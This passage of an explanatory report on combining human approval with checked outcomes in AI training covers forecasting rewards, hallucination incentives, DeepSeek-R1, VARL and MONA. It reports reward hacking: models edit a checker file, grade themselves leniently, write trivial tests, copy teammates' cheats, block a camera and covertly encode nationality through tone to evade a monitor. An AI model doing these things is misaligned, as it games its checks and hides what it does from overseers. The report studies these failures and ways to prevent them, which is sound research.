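where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better. A reply without a readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward. The researchers later added about 100,000 questions that a program had written. Because the reward depended on the size of the error and not on beating rivals, the model had no reason to exaggerate, as forecasters do in a contest with one prize.

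The training method could still undermine the incentive to forecast honestly. GRPO, described in the first section, takes the difference between each answer's score and its group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 95% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.0025 if the event happens, and the 95% forecast scores better by 0.0975 if it doesn't, so the 95% forecast has the higher average score. After the division, however, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the gap. Because the 100% forecast scores better 95% of the time, training pushes the model toward false certainty.

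Turtel and colleagues found that with standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. Their best model used ReMax, a different method that also leaves out this division.

They tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

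| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the original model and the market. The researchers then simulated buying one share on each question, betting for the event when the model's probability was above the market price and against it when it was below. They added one cent to each price for costs. The trained model made $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39.

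A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money from it. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the model predicts 90%. The model's estimate is further from the truth than the market's, but it correctly implies that the price is too low, so buying at 51 cents earns 9 cents on average. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, the range where prices imply the most uncertainty.

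The simulation is weaker evidence than the Brier scores because larger bets would have moved the prices, and the model made a profit even before training.

### Keeping the answers from leaking

A forecasting record on past events means little if the forecaster had access to the results. They may appear in a language model's original training data or on a web page with the wrong date.

The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a researcher collects settled questions in June, including several of the form "Will this minister resign by December?" The only ones already settled are those where the minister resigned, so a model could learn to answer "yes" every time. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data. They made all the test forecasts for dates after the last training question had been resolved,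 and used another model to find news stories that revealed too much. They trained on each question only once, because the model memorized the results when questions were repeated.

Telling a model to ignore an outcome it knows is a poor substitute for testing it on outcomes it doesn't know. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome.

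The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained a model only on questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and assigns rewards when the answers arrive. Questions that take a long time to resolve are hard to use this way because training on them has to wait for the answers. Many of the questions written for the first project were designed to resolve within three to seven days, and a model trained on them may not become good at forecasting the next decade.

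Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web for evidence about past events, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. Training on 2,113 questions reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. Its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) and three other commercial models.

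This is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189. When the models could see that price, they all moved toward it and none reliably beat it. Afifi and colleagues hid the price because otherwise they would mostly have measured how well the models copied it. StarMine had a similar reason to compare analysts with their rivals, which gave only an average score to those who repeated the consensus.

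### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20.0 points per question behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

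The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. It found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

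Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested through August reliably beat that price and that 442 did worse. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price.

De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in late August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.

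In one Metaculus experiment, developers tried to improve an AI forecaster by adjusting its instructions so that its forecasts came closer to those of the site's users. The new instructions achieved this but did worse on real events, scoring 2.76 points per question instead of 4.71 across about 350 live questions. Agreement with a crowd isn't quite the same as its approval, but both are flawed targets because the crowd can be wrong or out of date.

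### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't require a probability. Like the 0-or-1 reward in the first section, they give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores higher on average by guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

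Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for that answer. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave none.

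Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set a matching penalty for mistakes. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer loses

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what happens to the model that is 30% sure.

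| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Average score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

The penalty could reflect how much harm a mistake would do, but that varies from one user to the next. Kalai and colleagues think telling the model the rule matters more. If the threshold is stated, one model can score best at every threshold by answering or abstaining as each requires. If it isn't, a model that abstains more often scores best under some penalties, and one that guesses more often scores best under others. They also want to change the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination, since developers would still have reason to favor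 guessing if the best-known rankings rewarded it.

Some of the latest models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the company has these high rates despite knowing about the problem.

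A low rate of wrong guesses doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about 6. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the first model scores higher, by about 52 points to 44. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, the second scores higher, by about 33 to 17. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas might prefer the first model, but a pharmacist might prefer the second because mistakes about medicines can do more harm.

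### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, introduced in the first section, is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. The model that is 30% sure earns 0.09 on average if it says 30%, and −0.4 if it says 100%. It still has a reason to answer, but it also has a reason to warn the user that the answer is probably wrong.

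The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, would not work here. It subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model with a well-calibrated confidence of 50% would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Training could therefore reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the model's best attempt. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, which is small enough that the answer most likely to be correct always gives the best average reward.

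This reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, as the first section described. It also made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. With the new reward, this rose to 69%. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

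The researchers also tried leaving the model's training unchanged and adding a second model to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. On HotpotQA, this worked nearly as well as the new reward, with a calibration error of 0.07 compared with 0.03. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the error was 0.24 for the second model and 0.21 for the new reward. Most of the benefit may therefore come from scoring confidence, whichever model states it, though running two models costs more.

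Training on forecasting may have a similar effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a small model on questions generated from daily news and found that it also invented fewer answers on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Repeated penalties for overconfident forecasts might also make a model more careful when recalling facts.

### Passing a check without doing the work

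Even a well-chosen score depends on a check that usually covers only part of what the developer wants. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests by recognizing the test inputs, which is a form of reward hacking.

The multiple-choice training in the first section rewarded correct options even when the reasoning was wrong. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning partway, added slight random noise to the question's picture, and had the model finish the reasoning several times. Sound reasoning should keep leading to the same answer, so they gave an extra reward for consistent answers. This raised average accuracy on six tests by 7.7 points with one training method but by only 0.9 with another, GRPO. A mistake that reliably leads to the same option still earns the extra reward.

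A check is especially weak when the model can influence it. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own answers during training. The model could increase its reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and it learned to approve almost everything. Its reward rose, but its score on an independent test of following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the model on examples with known grades and penalizing it for approving too many answers.

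Penalizing the visible signs of cheating can backfire. If a model loses points for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers would then find it harder to tell how the model passed a check.

Cheating can also spread between models that work together. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes experiments on teams of AI agents, models that carry out longer tasks by themselves. Most agents that rarely cheated alone began cheating after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and the habit carried over to new tasks. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. One faulty check can therefore affect work on tasks it doesn't score.

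Developers can catch some of this by keeping a test that isn't part of the reward. When the reward rises but the test score falls, Verma advises looking at each component of the reward and at what the model is doing.

### What outcome scoring leaves out

Outcome scoring needs a result people can agree on. One Polymarket question in Afifi and colleagues' study was whether Donald Trump would have "a diplomatic meeting with Iran" by June 30. Someone has to decide whether a phone call or a meeting between deputies counts. If the rules are vague, a forecaster can understand events perfectly and still lose points over the wording.

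Advice also often concerns a choice between options, and only the chosen option's outcome can be observed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. If the city doesn't change the funding, no one can score the forecast. If it does, crime may rise for the same reasons that led to the change, so the outcome may not show the funding's effect. AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and nobody yet has a good measure of how they do now.

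The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes. This lets them test cause and effect in a way they can't in the real world, though skill at the game may not carry over to public policy.

Many ordinary requests have no single correct answer. Dash and colleagues had a model turn each request into a checklist and used another model to judge each item. If someone asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. With a separate judge, this reward raised scores on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points.

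Averaging several judgments also helps cancel out the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes on $K$ checklist items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, which shrinks as the checklist grows. But an answer can earn most of the points while failing the requirement that matters most. A letter might have the right length, date and address but apologize for the wrong thing. An answer also gets no credit for anything the checklist's author forgot to include.

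Outcome-based scores can easily leave out qualities such as clarity and tact. Turtel and colleagues rewarded their model only for its numerical forecast, and some versions began mixing Chinese and English or writing gibberish in their explanations. Even with an accurate forecast, such an explanation would have been of little use to a client who wanted to know why the model expected an event. The researchers had to add penalties for unreadable text and for failing to explain the forecast.

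Highly capable models can still be unpleasant to work with. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but poor at understanding what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks it aims for whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's assessment, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

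## Combining human approval with checked outcomes in training

A programmed check can confirm that an answer is right, and human approval can identify an answer people like, but neither signal measures both. Developers who train a model on the two together have to decide how much each one should count, and on which requests.

### Four ways to combine the signals

Suppose a user asks how much interest they will pay on a loan, and a chatbot writes three answers. The first is friendly and confident but gives the wrong amount. The second is clear, gives the right amount and shows the calculation. The third is curt and gives only the right amount. Let $A$ be an approval score from 0 to 1, and let $C$ be 1 if the amount is right and 0 if it is wrong. The friendly answer has $A = 0.9$, the clear one $A = 0.6$ and the curt one $A = 0.2$.

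The simplest design is a weighted sum, where $w$ is the weight on approval:

$$R = wA + (1-w)C$$

A gate counts approval only if the answer passes the check:

$$R = C \times A$$

With routing, the developer uses separate signals for different kinds of request. A math problem might go to a check and a request for a poem to a reward model:

$$R = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the request has a checkable answer} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

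| Design | Friendly but wrong | Clear and right | Curt and right | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone, or routing to the reward model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Friendly |
| Check alone, or routing to the check | 0 | 1 | 1 | Clear and curt tie |
| Sum with 50% on approval | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Clear |
| Sum with 80% on approval | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.36 | Friendly |
| Gate | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Clear |

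Under the sum, the friendly answer scores higher than the clear one when $0.9w > 0.6w + (1-w)$, or when $w$ is above about 77%. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the approval scores would lower it to about 63%. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gaps between scores are wider when raters agree more strongly, so a weight of 50% can give approval more influence in one training run than in another.

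A gate doesn't need a weight. Wrong answers score 0, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one as long as approval scores are always positive. If they could be negative, a right answer that people disliked would score below a wrong one. But when all the answers to a hard question fail the check, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that question. A gate also depends heavily on the check. If the reference amount is out of date, the best answer scores 0 however many people approve of it.

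Training in stages uses the signals one after another. Suppose the developer trains on the check first and then on approval, each time with a penalty for moving away from the model that began the stage. Applying the formula for a fully trained model from the first section twice gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,C(y)/\tau_1 + A(y)/\tau_2}$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set the strength of the penalty in each stage. In theory, then, two full stages give the same result as training once on a weighted sum. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\tau_1 = 0.25$, the first stage cuts the friendly answer's share to 0.9%. A second stage with $\tau_2 = 0.25$ raises it only to about 5%, but one with $\tau_2 = 0.05$ raises it to 88%. Too much training on approval at the end can therefore undo the earlier training on correctness.

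### What economics suggests about the weights

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect these teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students some of the answers.

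In their model, a worker divides effort $t$ among several tasks at a personal cost $c(t)$. Pay rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance, so the worker chooses $t$ to maximize

$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - c(t)$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the performance that the employer can expect to measure. The employer's actual benefit, $B(t)$, does not appear in this expression. Knowing how the worker will respond, the employer chooses $\alpha$ to maximize

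$$B(t) - c(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

The last term is the cost of making a worker's pay depend on luck. It grows with their dislike of risk, $r$, and with the noise in the measurements, $\Sigma$.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week, half on basic skills and half on creative thinking. Students need both, so let the benefit be the product of the hours, $20 \times 20 = 400$. A bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend four extra hours on basic skills and to move ten hours there from creative thinking. The benefit falls to $34 \times 10 = 340$, even though the teacher is working more and test scores have gone up.

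Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. A fixed salary can be best even when the employer has a good objective measure of some of the work. This may be why a magazine pays a freelancer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary. The bank whose pay records Groysberg and colleagues studied used another compromise. Client votes strongly affected analysts' pay, and very large forecast errors put their jobs at risk.

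Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that employers put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. Routing is similar, except that one model does both jobs, so training on one kind of request can affect its answers to the other.

A manager's opinion can make up for gaps in an objective measure. But Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, point out that a court can't enforce a promise to pay bonuses based on opinion. A firm keeps that promise only if it values its continuing relationship with the worker more than the money it would save by breaking it. If objective measures alone would work well enough, the firm has less to lose by breaking the promise, and bonuses based on opinion may become impossible.

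In other circumstances, the two kinds of measure support each other. Baker and colleagues show that a firm may be able to make a profit only by using both. In an earlier version of the paper, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) add that more accurate objective measures can justify putting more weight on opinion, because they make the relationship more valuable and so give the firm more reason to keep its promises.

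Much of this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI training. A model has no personal cost of effort and needs no compensation for risk. A noisy reward can still mislead training, but developers can average it over many answers. A model doesn't earn a salary either. If the reward leaves out clarity, the model keeps whatever habits it started with unless other training changes them. The concern that an employer might break a promise to pay a subjective bonus doesn't apply when a developer writes the reward into a program.

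Tasks may also compete less for an AI system than for a teacher with limited hours, because one answer can be both correct and clear. The economic models still give good reason to expect trouble with whatever the reward leaves out, but developers can't use them to set $w$. They have to choose it by testing the combined reward, and such tests can miss problems, as OpenAI's did with its GPT-4o update.

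### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried training on checks alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model named R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason without first having it imitate worked examples. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For accuracy, a program checked final answers to math problems against known solutions and ran tests on code. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between set markers. DeepSeek left the content of the reasoning unrestricted because it thought human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. It also did not use a reward model, because it had seen models exploit reward models in long training runs.

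R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a US high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began checking its own work more often, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward did not discourage this, because a correct final answer earned the same score however confusing the reasoning was. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had left out.

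To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four stages. It first had the original base model imitate several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then trained the model on checks, with an extra reward for sticking to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

In the third stage, DeepSeek trained the base model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct answers, most of which the second-stage model had written, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. In the final stage, DeepSeek used checks to score answers in math, code and logic, and reward models to score responses to general requests.

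| Model | AIME | Chinese math olympiad | Following instructions (IFEval) | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after training on checks | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after checks and reward models | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

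Each kind of training mostly improved what it rewarded. Training on checked outcomes raised AIME accuracy by 15 points, barely changed how well the model followed instructions, and slightly lowered its ArenaHard score. The last stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but less than 2 on each math test. R1-Zero still did better than the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad, so making the model more readable and versatile may have reduced its mathematical skill somewhat.

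The gains in the last two columns are less impressive than they look. In both tests, an AI model picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek had trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged using the ArenaHard prompt format. R1 may therefore have learned partly to write the kind of answer that such an AI judge picks. No people voted on those pairs, so the signal only imitated human approval. R1 did rank well with the people who voted on Chatbot Arena, but a model trained in some other way might have done so too.

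To guard against the reward model's mistakes, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times in randomized order, dropped pairs with similar scores, and kept the preferred and rejected answers about equally long overall. Even so, when it trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This fits the calculation for training in stages, in which briefly training on approval at the end does little harm, but doing so for long can undo earlier training.

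The reward for sticking to one language did much less harm to performance. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent, left math performance about the same, and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this because people prefer readable reasoning. A program can measure language mixing by counting words, so DeepSeek could reward something people like without asking anyone to vote on it.

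DeepSeek's account is more detailed than OpenAI's description of its GPT-4o reward, but it dates from January 2025, and DeepSeek may well train its models differently now.

### Reasoning before answering

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason at length before answering, as R1-Zero does, but the whole reward came from a model of human preferences, which scored only the final answer. The method thus uses the long reasoning found in outcome-based training without checking whether the answer is correct.

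To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained matching models that answered immediately. After training on about 7,500 requests from real conversations, the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reasoned first averaged 44.0 on three chat tests, compared with 35.8 for the version that didn't. The reasoning version also did better than a Llama model nearly nine times its size. It had learned to list the requirements of a request and revise its plan before writing.

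Tests with definite answers improved less, and some got worse. Training raised the chat average of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 23.1 to 39.2, but its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 28.2 to 20.1, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 75.4 to 71.5. Most of the IFBench loss came from an earlier step, in which the model imitated another model's answers, and the preference reward didn't reverse it. Someone who asked for a summary in exactly 50 words might find the trained model more pleasant to read but less likely to stick to the limit.

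### Learning from human examples

Votes aren't the only way to capture qualities that a check leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of good work instead. Their method, VARL, trains two models together. One writes answers, and the other, a discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an answer came from the examples and not from the first model. A gate combines this estimate with the check:

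$$R = C \times D$$

An answer gets a high reward only if it is correct and resembles the examples. $D$ measures how closely the answer resembles human work, not whether people approve of it, since no one rates the model's answers.

The researchers first tested VARL on fixing errors in computer programs, using 22,000 human-written corrections as examples. Human programmers usually change as little as possible, but a model trained only to pass tests learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, close to the level reached with tests alone, and its edits were about as small as the human ones, which makes them much easier for a programmer to review.

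In a second experiment, models wrote short stories. There was no fact to check, so an AI judge decided whether each story was better than a human one. The human examples were stories that Reddit users had scored highly. Popularity therefore influenced both parts of the reward, through the AI judge's preferences and the Reddit scores. VARL's stories beat human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. A model trained only on the judge's decisions won slightly more often, but more than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

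In the third experiment, the model had to combine several numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the file that checked its answers. When trained on that check alone, it soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the file instead. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help. At every strength the researchers tried, more than 96% of answers still involved cheating. With VARL, 1% did, and real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

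The discriminator helped because it kept learning during training. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples and a fraction $\pi$ of the model's answers have some feature, an ideal discriminator gives answers with that feature a score of

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

The examples in this experiment came from another AI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If 90% of the trained model's answers cheat, a cheating answer scores $0.1/(0.1+0.9)$, or 10%, while an honest one scores 90%. A cheating answer's score falls as cheating becomes more common. Damani and colleagues saw cheating rise briefly around step 30 and then fall to almost nothing.

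They also compared the gate with an unweighted sum, $C + D$. The choice made little difference for fixing programs. In the arithmetic task, however, the sum still gave a cheating answer about 1 point for passing the faulty test, even when the discriminator had detected the cheating, whereas the gate gave it almost nothing. A gate can therefore protect against a bad check as well as misplaced approval.

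These were small models on narrow tasks, and training two models against each other can be unstable. The method also needs good examples, because the discriminator would have rewarded cheating if most of the examples had contained it.

### The case against rewarding outcomes

In most of these designs, checking outcomes corrects for human approval of work that only looks good. Some researchers think outcomes are the more dangerous signal, because rewarding them encourages any strategy that works, including ones people would reject if they understood them.

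In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), also known as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun want AI systems to earn trust by breaking a task into steps that people can understand and judging each step on its merits. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its plan for unfolding, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

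There are two main arguments against training AI systems only on outcomes. Many important decisions, such as those about long-term policy, have no results to train on until it is too late. And once AI systems become capable enough, tampering with a measurement may be easier than achieving what it was meant to measure. Suppose a company wants an AI business adviser. It could train the adviser on the company's profits, or on an experienced manager's judgment of each recommendation before anyone acts on it. It could also combine the two by having the manager rule out bad options and then using predicted profits to choose among the rest.

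Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training on results usually does better on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way had already overtaken more structured ones. The success of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek left free to reason in ways people might not choose, has since strengthened the point. The dispute is partly about whether unfamiliar strategies are a benefit or a danger, and they can be both.

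Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. (*Thoughts on process based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the idea in Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay.) Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step of a task for everything that follows:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA rewards the step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

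$$r_i^{\text{immediate}} + r_i^{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing what the step leads to. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests 0.9 whether they are thorough or trivial, because all of them are valid. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones, for a reward of 0.6 or 1.0. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. MONA credits that step with 0.9 either way, so it doesn't reward the model for making its tests easier.

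Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and received high reward, although its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA and an equally imperfect overseer, the model's measured reward was lower but its programs were better.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing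 a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and raising doubts about an English applicant with the same income and expenses. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

The third experiment was a simple game in which a program earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera was meant to end the game after one block, but a program trained in the ordinary way learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in a second. A program trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped.

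The researchers designed all three tasks to reward cheating, so the results show how such behavior can arise but not how common it is. The two language-model tasks also had only two steps each, far fewer than many real jobs.

The type of approval mattered a great deal. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer formed its judgment by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The hidden signals returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against approval given in hindsight, the method Liang and colleagues used to make shopping chatbots exaggerate less. Judging in hindsight makes it harder for a model to win approval with a false promise, while MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick several steps ahead.

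MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply is a single step and the person judging it may approve. It also doesn't stop a model from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using MONA alongside better ways to judge single steps.

MONA also limits performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a real improvement in play. But an AI business adviser told to increase profits might find a way to do so through fraud.

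Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring first. They expected the method to become useful as AI systems learned strategies that people could no longer follow. Models have become much more capable since then, so the advice may need revisiting. The risk also depends on the task. Rewarding an agent for a month's profits leaves much more room for harm than rewarding the right answer to a math problem.

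### Written grading criteria

Judging a step or an answer in advance requires a standard. Developers increasingly write one down as a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI model or a person applies to each answer. Rubrics fall between approval and outcomes, because some criteria concern facts that a program could check and others are matters of taste.

The checklists that Dash and colleagues used for following instructions mostly contain factual criteria. Partial credit makes the reward less noisy but also pays for incomplete answers. If $Y_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for meeting some of $K$ criteria exceeds the reward under a strict pass-or-fail rule by

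$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k - \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k$$

An answer that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0.9 from the average and 0 from the product, so $\Delta$ is 0.9. Dash and colleagues worked out when a checklist is certain to guide training better than a single overall judgment. Assume the judge's mistakes on different criteria are independent. For an answer that should fail, the condition is

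$$\big(e_{\text{item}} + a\,\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le e_{\text{single}}$$

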